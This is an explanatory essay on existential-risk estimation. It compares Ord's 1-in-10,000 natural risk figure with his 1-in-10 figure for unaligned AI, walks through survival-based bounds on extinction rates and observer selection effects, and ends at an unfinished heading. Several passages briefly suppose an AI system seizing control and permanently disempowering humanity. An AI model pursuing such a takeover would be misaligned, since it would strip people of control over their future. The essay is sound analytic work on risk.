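# From natural extinction rates to one-in-ten estimates of AI catastrophe

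## The two estimates and the terms needed to compare them

Humanity could die out from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption, or from something people have made, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or artificial intelligence (AI). For several decades philosophers and scientists have tried to estimate the probability of these dangers. They usually give tiny figures for natural causes, but often 5%, 10% or more for AI.

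In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk from natural causes over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000. He put the risk from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at about 1 in 10, which is a thousand times higher. Judging whether that gap is reasonable requires knowing what each number measures.

### Ord's table

Both numbers are estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Extinction is the most obvious form, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. A new dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible it was.

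Michael Aird's (2020) database of published risk estimates includes every row of Ord's table. All the table's figures are for the hundred years to 2120.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
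| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

The rows for anthropogenic risks, those that human activity creates, add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens is just under 18%, or roughly 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of that. Nearly all the natural risk comes from supervolcanoes, with asteroids and comets contributing a hundredth as much. Ord's guess for the total risk over the whole twentieth century is about 1 in 100.

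Ord counts pandemics of natural origin among the anthropogenic risks because the danger from them may have grown over time. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he explained that people may now be more likely to start such pandemics and that a connected world spreads them further. He reserves the word "natural" for hazards that have not been growing, because humanity's long survival is good evidence of safety only for those. This choice makes very little difference to the comparison with AI, since counting these pandemics as natural would double the natural total to about 1 in 5,000.

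### How firm the numbers are

Ord gives numbers because he thinks a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. But he calls the numbers subjective, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect readers of the book to feel compelled to accept them. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, or power of ten. According to the table's caption, each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

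Read literally, the caption implies an AI risk between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and a natural risk between 1 in 30,000 and about 1 in 3,300. The AI risk is then between 110 and 9,000 times the natural risk, or roughly two to four orders of magnitude higher.

In the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird doubted that a factor of 3 is wide enough. Estimates of asteroid risk can draw on observations and fairly well-established models, though even these are imperfect guides to existential risk. There is much less evidence to draw on for AI. Aird also noted that when an estimate is as high as 10%, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. The AI estimates in Aird's database are spread more widely than the caption would suggest. Those given as single figures range from 0.05% to 50%, although they do not all describe quite the same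 event.

Ord's rounding is another reason to think the caveat too modest. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that he had rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of 10. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can move a number by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, which uses up the caveat's whole margin for error before counting any mistakes about AI. Ord gave no new numbers in the talk, but he said that none of the risks had moved very far and that developments in AI since the book had been mixed, with no clear overall direction.

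Ord's figures also reflect his expectation that humanity will notice the larger dangers and act on them. If people kept mostly ignoring them, his estimate of the total risk this century would be about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. So the AI estimate depends partly on a forecast of human effort, while the supervolcano estimate hardly does.

### Yearly rates and century probabilities

Researchers often express natural risk as the natural extinction rate, μ (mu), which is the chance that humanity dies out in any one year from causes not of its own making. Ord's figures are for a century, so comparing the two requires converting one of them.

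Suppose the rate stays constant. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving a hundred years in a row is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself a hundred times. For small μ this is very nearly e^(−100μ), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of dying out at some point in the century is whatever remains:

p = 1 − e^(−100μ)

If the rate μ is one in a million per year, then 100μ is 0.0001, e^(−0.0001) is 0.9999 to four places, and p is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's total for natural risks. At rates this low, the formula gives almost the same result as multiplying the yearly rate by 100. At higher rates, multiplying overstates the risk because humanity can die out only once. For example, one entry in Aird's database implies a yearly risk of about 0.35%, which comes to about 30% over a century, not 35%.

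The assumption of a constant rate suits asteroids and volcanoes reasonably well, but not AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think an AI catastrophe could happen in the following year, though it well might within a hundred years. His 10% is a probability for the whole hundred years, so converting it to a steady 0.1% a year adds a claim he did not make.

### Priors, odds and Bayes factors

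The remaining terms concern how evidence should change a probability. Suppose a car will not start on a winter morning, and the driver wonders whether the battery is flat. The driver can start by looking at similar past cases, such as all the winter breakdowns that a local garage attended last year. This set of cases is the reference class. If the battery was flat in one case out of five, that frequency is the base rate. It gives the driver a prior, which is the probability before taking new evidence into account. As odds, the prior is 1 to 4, meaning one flat battery for every four breakdowns with some other cause.

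The driver now tries the headlights, and they are dim. Suppose headlights are dim in 80% of cases where the battery is flat and 10% of cases where it isn't. Dim headlights are then eight times as likely with a flat battery as without one. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by it gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The probability after the evidence, called the posterior, is therefore two in three.

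The choice of reference class can matter as much as the evidence. If the car is old, the driver might count only breakdowns of old cars, and perhaps half of those had flat batteries. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, and the same dim headlights (assuming they are equally strong evidence in old cars) give 8 to 1, or 89%. Two people who agree about the headlights could still give different probabilities for a flat battery because they chose different reference classes.

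In odds, Ord's natural figure is 1 to 9,999 and his AI figure is 1 to 9. Someone who took the natural figure as a prior for AI would need a Bayes factor of about 1,100 to reach Ord's conclusion, meaning evidence about 1,100 times likelier in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in a world that was not. That is a large factor for a single observation, but the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Three such pieces would be enough if each were a little over ten times likelier in the first world. Three versions of the same argument would count only once because they are not independent.

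### Where the two figures do not match

The two estimates don't cover quite the same outcomes. The evidence for low natural risk is mainly about extinction. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which is direct evidence against a high natural extinction rate. As Aird's essay notes, Ord accepts that the argument is less clear-cut for an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. The AI figure covers much more than extinction. Ord described it to Wiblin and colleagues as the chance that humanity loses control of its future in a bad way. People might survive such a loss of control, which is usually called disempowerment if it is permanent. If half of all AI catastrophes left survivors, to take an arbitrary share, the extinction risk from AI would be 5%, and the gap between the estimates would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 500.

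The AI row is also vague about which causes it covers, a problem that asteroid impact doesn't have. Ord mostly has in mind a system that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals. But Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 also includes systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, or that faithfully serve a malicious owner. If the estimate leaves these out and they are dangerous, Ord's total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10.

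Humanity's long survival gives an upper bound on natural extinction risk, not a best guess. In the interview, Ord put that bound at something less than 1 in 2,000 per century, and the true risk could be far lower. His 10% for AI is a best guess, so the true risk may be higher or lower. Comparing the upper bound for natural risk with the best guess for AI therefore tends to make the gap look smaller than it is. Ord avoids this in his table by using his best guess for natural risk, 1 in 10,000. Many quick comparisons don't, so it helps to check which kind of natural figure they use.

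The estimates also cover different periods. Ord's period ends in 2120. Aird's database also contains a 5% estimate of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. A 2017 survey of AI experts also produced a 5% estimate, but for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome with no end date, so the two 5% figures are answers to different questions. Natural rates are averages over very long periods, and a particular century can be safer than the average. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Ord puts the chance for the coming century at no more than a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of that size and none is on course to hit.

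Ord also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, rather than to when people die. If an AI system took irreversible control in 2110 and the last humans died in 2150, Ord would count the catastrophe within his hundred years, but a forecaster estimating the chance of human extinction by 2120 would not.

These corrections are worth making, but they still leave a difference of several hundredfold. Counting only extinction and matching the end dates might lower the AI figure by a factor of a few, or by more if almost every AI catastrophe would leave survivors. Replacing the upper bound on natural extinction risk with a best guess widens the gap.

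Two arguments could justify so large a difference. One accepts the natural rate as a prior for AI and then offers evidence strong enough to overcome it. The other holds that the natural rate was never a suitable prior, because our ancestors did not have to survive advanced AI. Ord takes the second view. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity's record of survival lowers whatever probability one first gave to extinction by asteroid, but that no similar record lowers the probability for dangers of our own making. He added that this does not show those dangers to be high. He therefore estimates the risk from AI separately, multiplying an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of their future.

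## How long survival limits the natural extinction rate

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord gives this as his reason for thinking natural risk is below 1% a century.

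The argument doesn't depend on a list of hazards, and nobody knows whether the current list is complete. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and worked out only in 1980 that an impact could cause a mass extinction. A list of natural hazards from 1950 might well have left out asteroids, but an estimate from the same year based on human survival would have covered them, because our ancestors had always been exposed to that risk.

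### The derivation

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this reasoning into a formal bound on μ. They assume μ is constant, so the chance of surviving at least t years is e^(−μt).

They then set t to the length of time humanity has survived and calculate how probable that survival would have been at different values of μ. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in a million a year, it is e^(−0.2), or 82%. Statisticians call these probabilities the likelihoods of the two rates. Dividing each by the likelihood of a near-zero rate gives its relative likelihood. For the near-zero rate they use 1 in 100 million a year, which would have given humanity a 99.8% chance of lasting this long. Dividing by 0.998 barely changes the result, so e^(−μt) can serve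 as the relative likelihood.

The remaining step is to choose a cut-off, below which a rate counts as too high to fit the record. With a cut-off of 0.1 and a record of 200,000 years, the calculation is:

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1

200,000μ = 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10)

μ = 2.303 / 200,000 = 0.0000115

A cut-off of 0.1 gives an upper bound of about 1 in 87,000 a year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. For a cut-off of 0.01, the 2.303 in the calculation becomes 4.605. For a cut-off of one in a million, it becomes 13.8, which gives a rate of 0.000069 a year. The paper rounds this to 1 in 14,000. Making the cut-off 100,000 times stricter raises the bound only sixfold.

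Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeat the calculation for four possible starting dates. Their yearly rates are below, with the equivalent chance of extinction per century in brackets.

| Starting point | Years of survival | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.01 | Cut-off one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 870) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 435) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 145) |
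| Older fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1,370) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 685) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 230) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 2,550) | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1,280) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 425) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 8,700) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 4,300) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1,450) |

The top row agrees well with a rougher bound that Ord (2015) gave in an earlier talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?* He put the extinction risk from all natural causes together at less than 1% per century, and probably less than 0.1%.

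The comparison with AI depends heavily on the choice of row and column. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is about 15 times the strictest bound from the species' own record, and 87 times the same record's bound at the 0.1 cut-off. The ratio gets close to a thousand only with the two-million-year record of the whole genus, at the 0.1 cut-off.

Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is just below that last bound of 1 in 8,700. At his rate, a species has an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so we can hardly tell his estimate from no risk at all using the survival of *Homo sapiens* alone. Support for a figure that low has to come from the longer record of the genus or from evidence about particular hazards.

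### From likelihoods to probabilities

The 0.1 cut-off is a relative likelihood, which only compares how well two rates predict our survival. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year. In the terms of the car example, survival gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a near-zero rate over a rate of 1 in 87,000. Someone who began by thinking the higher rate twenty times as probable would still think it twice as probable after taking our survival into account.

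Getting a probability requires a prior over all the possible rates. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every value of μ as equally probable before taking survival into account. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives a posterior in which the chance that μ exceeds any value x is e^(−xt). This equals the relative likelihood of x, so with a flat prior the relative likelihood can be read as the probability that the rate is above x. Under this prior, there is a 10% chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year, and a one-in-a-million chance that it is above 1 in 14,000.

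The average of this posterior is 1/t, or 1 in 200,000 per year, which is about 1 in 2,000 per century. Ord seems to use much the same reasoning in his book. According to the *Summary of The Precipice*, his best guess from the survival record is a risk below 0.05% (1 in 2,000) per century, and he is extremely confident that the risk is below 0.34%. With a flat prior, the chance that the rate is higher than 0.34% per century is about 1 in 1,000.

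A flat prior over rates between zero and 1 in 10,000 a year heavily favours the higher ones, because nine tenths of that range is above 1 in 100,000. A common alternative for rates of rare events is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a probability density inversely proportional to its square root. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) used it for the overall rate of eruptions. For human survival, using the Jeffreys prior instead of the flat one halves the average extinction rate to 1 in 4,000 per century and cuts the chance of a rate above 1 in 87,000 a year from 10% to about 3%.

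Someone who doesn't know even the rate's order of magnitude might give equal weight to each power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The average then falls to about 1 in 11,000 per century, but it depends on where the range begins. Starting the range at 1 in 10 billion lowers the average to about 1 in 20,000.

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) estimates the chance of a failure that has not yet occurred as 1/(3n) per period, where n is the number of periods so far. With n at 200,000 years, the formula gives 1 in 600,000 per year, or about 1 in 6,000 per century.

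The same 200,000 years of survival can thus yield best guesses of extinction risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 per century, depending on the prior. Survival supplies only the likelihood, so it can't settle which prior is right. The choice of prior matters much less for ruling out high rates, since under all these priors, surviving this long makes a natural risk of 1% per century very unlikely.

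### Extinction rates of other species

So far the argument uses only one species, which has not died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their bound against several kinds of indirect evidence, beginning with the extinction rates of other mammals. If the bound is sound, similar species should not go extinct much more often than it allows. These data are also less open to survivorship bias, because the extinction of another mammal would not usually have prevented people from existing to study it.

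Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, one species in a million dies out in an average year, so a single species has a yearly extinction risk of one in a million.

Estimates for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a chance of about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 5,600 per century for each species. The highest estimate comes from fossils. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) reached the lowest by inferring past extinctions from the family trees of living species, a method other researchers have criticised. They argued that the usual benchmark of 1 for species in general was much too high, and Brown University (2014) reported their overall result as roughly 0.1. Estimates for primates, also from family trees, range from 0.22 to 0.36.

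*Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a higher background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 2 per million species-years. That is about a sixth of the 1 in 87,000 bound, but it is above the tightest bound for the genus *Homo*. The highest mammal estimate, 1.8 per million species-years, is also above the *Homo* bound. At that rate, a lineage would have less than a 3% chance of lasting two million years.

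Humans may be harder to kill off than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are very numerous, all of which tend to protect a species. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that large bodies and long generations, which humans also have, sometimes go with a higher extinction risk.

Extinct relatives of modern humans make a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) have a median lifespan of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 years after a correction for undiscovered fossils. At a constant extinction rate of μ per year, half of all species are gone after 0.693/μ years. A median of 620,000 years therefore implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 8,900 per century, and 970,000 years implies about 1 in 14,000. Ord's 1 in 10,000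 is between the two.

These lifespans probably overstate the risk of natural catastrophe. The *Summary of The Precipice* points out that the fossil record can count a species as extinct when it gradually evolved into another one. Our ancestors also probably drove some other hominins to extinction, which was a kind of anthropogenic risk.

### How often catastrophes happen

A hazard can't cause extinction more often than it occurs. If a type of natural disaster could reliably kill everyone and happened more often than the bound allows, the bound would be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list the average time between events for each of the main candidates. The right-hand column converts that time to a chance per century.

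| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Super-eruption, older estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Super-eruption, newer estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt (vast, prolonged lava flows) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
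| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Vacuum collapse (a hypothetical decay of empty space) | over 1 billion years | under 1 in 10 million |

The exception is the newer estimate for super-eruptions, which are explosive eruptions of magnitude 8 or more that throw out at least a thousand billion tonnes of material. The estimate is one every 17,000 years, or 5.9 per 100,000 years. That is five times the 1 in 87,000 bound but below the most conservative bound of 6.9 per 100,000 years, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds even that one. The true frequency could still be well above the conservative bound, because the 95% interval runs from one eruption every 5,200 years to one every 48,000 years.

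The 17,000-year figure comes from Rougier and colleagues, who used a database of large eruptions over the past 100,000 years. Geologists had often rounded the magnitudes, and older eruptions were more likely to be missing. The record contained only four eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of what the researchers expected from the pattern for other sizes. They concluded that perhaps eight more have yet to be found. The estimate therefore depends partly on eruptions that nobody has direct evidence for yet, though gaps in the record make it plausible that some are missing.

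Even if the figure is right, the bound can still hold, because a super-eruption need not cause extinction. At one every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* would have lived through about twelve. If each had a chance q of killing everyone, the probability of surviving all twelve would be about e^(−12q). This probability is 0.1 when q is about 0.2. At that cut-off, our survival is compatible with super-eruptions being this common as long as no more than about one in five causes extinction.

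The proportion is probably far lower than that. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter when averaged over decades, although a short one could have gone undetected. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) consider it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as some researchers once thought, and report that volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could kill everyone.

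This matters for Ord's total because nearly all of the natural risk he estimates comes from supervolcanoes. With one super-eruption every 17,000 years, his 1 in 10,000 per century implies that about one in sixty eruptions would permanently destroy humanity's potential. The *Summary of The Precipice* attributes most of this risk to an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. If the volcanologists are right, Ord's figure for natural *extinction* alone should be well below 1 in 10,000, and the gap with AI risk would be larger if AI catastrophes often mean extinction.

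Asteroids raise a smaller version of the same difficulty. Impacts by objects at least 1 km across are more frequent than the tightest bound on the extinction rate for *Homo*, but researchers doubt that the smaller of these impacts would cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to severely disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that some scholars think part of humanity would survive even a repeat of the ten-kilometre impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. They also report that surveys have found about 95% of the asteroids over 1 km across, which lowers the estimated chance of such an impact in the coming century to 1 in 120,000.

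Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider mass extinctions, in which many widespread species die out within a geologically short time. The fossil record contains five major ones in the past 541 million years, a rate of about one in a million per century. Including 13 lesser ones raises the rate to about 1 in 300,000. Ord suggests in his book that perhaps only events on this scale could kill a species as widespread as ours. If so, natural extinction risk would be about a hundredth of his figure of 1 in 10,000, even if every major mass extinction were certain to kill us off. This would understate the risk if something that spared most other species could still wipe out humans.

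### The assumption of a constant rate

The derivation assumes that every year is equally dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that if the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average. But the average could be low even if the rate rose recently. At the 0.1 cut-off, the yearly rates over 200,000 years can add up to at most 2.303. If all of that risk fell within the last 10,000 years, the rate in that period could have been 1 in 4,300 a year, or 1 in 44 per century. So the bound is useful for estimating risk in the coming century only if natural hazards have not recently become much more dangerous.

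Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) tested this directly for volcanoes in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*. Large eruptions send sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and some of it settles on the Antarctic ice. In an ice core from Dome C, the researchers counted 678 eruptions of roughly magnitude 6.5 or more and 75 of roughly magnitude 7 or more. The running total rises in nearly a straight line over the 200,000 years. It doesn't steepen at the end of either of the last two ice ages, when melting ice might have set off more eruptions by taking weight off the crust. Most of these eruptions are much smaller than the ones that might threaten humanity (each step in magnitude means ten times as much erupted material), so the result is strong evidence about large eruptions but weaker evidence about the very largest.

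The assumption also has a longer history in the study of fossils. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a law of constant extinction, which *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes as the claim that, in the same ecological context, a group's chance of dying out does not depend on its age. Later studies have found that this holds only some of the time. According to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*, age made no difference to insects' extinction risk in stable periods, but older groups were at greater risk during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports that old and young dinosaur species were equally at risk over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but that older species died out faster in the last ten million years of that period.

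Marine animals show the opposite pattern. Older genera survive better, mainly because the fragile ones have already gone extinct. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) asked whether these genera had become tougher over time. In their model, each genus has a fixed toughness from its origin and has good or bad luck at every extinction event. The model reproduced most of the variation in survival, and letting toughness grow with age barely improved the fit.

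The posterior for humans follows from much the same reasoning. Nobody knows what extinction rate our species started with, and each further century of survival makes a low rate more probable, even if the rate never changed.

If the natural extinction risk to humans has fallen over time, the bound overstates the current risk but still holds as an upper limit. The risk may have fallen as humans spread, because species with small ranges are more likely to die out. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* reports that, in a sample of more than 26,000 species, older ones tended to have larger ranges. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, people lived only in Africa, when a disaster on that one continent might have killed them all.

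Baum accepts that the hazards have probably stayed about the same, but he doubts that human vulnerability has stayed the same too. He argues that modern civilisation is so different from the small societies that survived past disasters that their survival is poor evidence about its resilience. This objection is stronger against using the bound for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction, because a disaster would still have to kill people everywhere to end the species.

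### The choice of starting date

The bound tightens in proportion to the length of the record. Starting the record at the origin of *Homo* rather than at the Ethiopian fossils makes the bound ten times tighter, so the choice of starting point needs a better justification than convenience.

The choice between 200,000 and 315,000 years depends mostly on anatomy. The older fossils, from Morocco, are modern in many respects but may have a more primitive braincase. The two figures differ only by a factor of about 1.6, which is too small to change any conclusion about AI.

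The argument for counting back two million years is that earlier humans survived the same asteroids and volcanoes with fewer means of protection, so we should be at least as safe. But the arithmetic doesn't determine where the count should start. As Baum notes, human evolution goes back to the origin of life. Starting a billion years ago would give a bound of about 1 in 4 million per century, and the same bound would apply to every living species, including those now close to extinction. The record is informative only for the period in which our ancestors were vulnerable to similar threats.

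The genus bound also does not account for the extinctions of several *Homo* species during the two million years that the genus has survived. A genus with several species can survive the loss of one, but *Homo sapiens* is now the only species left. The lifespans of hominin species do reflect those extinctions, and they suggest a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, close to the genus bound. That makes 1 in 10,000 a reasonable estimate, but the evidence does not establish it as an upper limit.

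Later writers have not always distinguished between the two. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins repeat both the 2019 result, as a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000, and Baum's warning about modern civilisation. That figure combines the longest record with the loosest of the three cut-offs. At the same cut-off, the record of our own species gives a bound ten times as high.

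## Whether survivors can trust their own record

The bound on natural extinction depends on humanity's record of survival. If humanity had died out 150,000 years ago, nobody would now be estimating μ, so anyone who does the calculation will find an unbroken record, whether natural hazards are rare or their ancestors were lucky. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can look back only on histories that produced them.

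Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) gave an extreme version of the objection in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not rule out a universe in which some cosmic disaster sterilises a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years. Earth would then be an extremely lucky exception, but so would every other place with observers. If that reasoning is sound, 200,000 years of human survival is almost no evidence about μ.

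### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the bias. Their title refers to the histories that left no observers to look back on them. The model, first published in Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, uses only P, the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q, the chance that humanity survives it. For an eruption on the scale of Toba, they supposed that P is 0.5 per million years and Q is 0.1.

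Among 2,000 planets like ours under those conditions, eruptions would strike 1,000, and observers would survive on only 100 of those. That leaves 1,100 planets with observers, of which 100 have an eruption in their geological record. Survivors who trusted that record would put the eruption rate at 1 in 11 when the true rate is 1 in 2, underestimating it by a factor of 5.5.

In general the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. When Q is zero, nobody survives a catastrophe, so every surviving planet has a blank record however common catastrophes are. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events certain to wipe out humanity. Extinction is such an event by definition, so their conclusion applies to the bound.

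They limited the claim to hazards that scientists estimate mainly from Earth's own past. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and watch supernovae in other galaxies, and neither count depends on our having survived. Supervolcanoes are harder to study from outside, and Ćirković and colleagues thought them perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe on Earth. The claim is therefore a problem for Ord's natural total, which comes almost entirely from supervolcanoes. It is also a problem for the survival argument, whose main attraction was that it covered hazards nobody has discovered yet.

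### Four models of when observers appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated their bound in response to the objection. They assumed that a new species cannot study its own history until it reaches a stage they call observerhood, when it can do things like date fossils. Counting only lineages that reach observerhood before dying out, they asked how many last longer than t years. The answer depends on how observerhood arrives, so they tried four possibilities.

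| Model | How observerhood arrives | What it might represent |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | One event, equally likely every year | A chance mutation that made language possible |
| Rising rate | One event that becomes likelier with time | Growing populations speeding up cultural change |
| Several steps | A sequence of chance events | Gradual development of tools, culture and language |
| Fixed time | After exactly τ years | Steady accumulation of traits, with no luck involved |

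In the single-step model, let θ be the yearly chance of the step. The likelihood of an extinction rate μ changes from e^(−μt) to:

((θ + μ)/θ) e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ+θ)t)

If observers appear quickly, θ is large and the expression reduces to e^(−μt), so there is no bias. The bias is worst when θ is close to zero and the expression becomes e^(−μt)(1 + μt). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives μt = 3.89, compared with 2.303 without the correction. The bound for the 200,000-year record therefore rises by a factor of 1.7, from 1 in 870 per century to about 1 in 515. At the one-in-a-million cut-off, it rises by a factor of only 1.2.

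A very slow step toward observerhood does little to make survivors' records misleading, because it makes observers rare without giving them long histories. Suppose the extinction risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and observerhood takes a million years on average. Nearly every lineage dies out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any lineage survives long enough to succeed later. Their observers therefore look back on a record of roughly 1,000 years, not 200,000.

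Each further step lengthens the record by about 1/μ years. With two steps, the observers in this example would appear after about 2,000 years. Extending the formula to three very slow steps raises the 0.1 bound on natural risk by a factor of 2.9. Extending it to ten such steps raises the bound by a factor of 6.7, to about 1 in 130 per century, which is still below 1%.

To make a 200,000-year record typical at a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to make the rising-rate model very steep. The chance of observers within the first 10,000 years then fell below one in a trillion, and the chance within 100,000 years was about 1%. Such a model is close to the fixed-time model, where the likelihood is:

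e^(−μ(t−τ))

Only the years after τ count as evidence. If observers always take 100,000 years to appear, half the record remains and the bound doubles. If they take 190,000 years, only 10,000 years remain and the bound rises twentyfold, to 1 in 44 per century. If τ equals the whole 200,000 years, survival is no evidence about μ, which is the case the objection describes.

### Could observers have come early?

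Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because it requires enormous luck in survival but allows none in how quickly a species develops science. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put the chance of lasting 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million. The figure is closer to 1 in 500 million, which slightly strengthens their argument. Someone who accepts that much luck in survival should also consider that science might develop early by luck. For the inference to fail, the chance that a species develops science within its first ten thousand years or so must be smaller than 1 in 200 million, and they find that degree of certainty excessive.

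This seems right, although ten thousand years is a hard case because nobody has much idea how to estimate the chance of fossil dating being developed so soon after the first modern humans. A less extreme example makes the argument easier to accept. At the same extinction rate, a lineage is about 22,000 times likelier to last 100,000 years than 200,000. Observers with the shorter record would therefore be more common unless developing fossil dating in half the time were at least 22,000 times less likely, and it is hard to see why it would be.

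The archaeological evidence is weaker. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago. Some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, yet none of them could date a fossil, and science did not develop until modern times. The African finds show that one stage on the way to science did not take a fixed time, but they don't show whether the later stages could have come much sooner. Still, a fixed total would require either that every stage took a fixed time or that delays in one stage somehow offset time saved in another.

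### A bound from the age of the Earth

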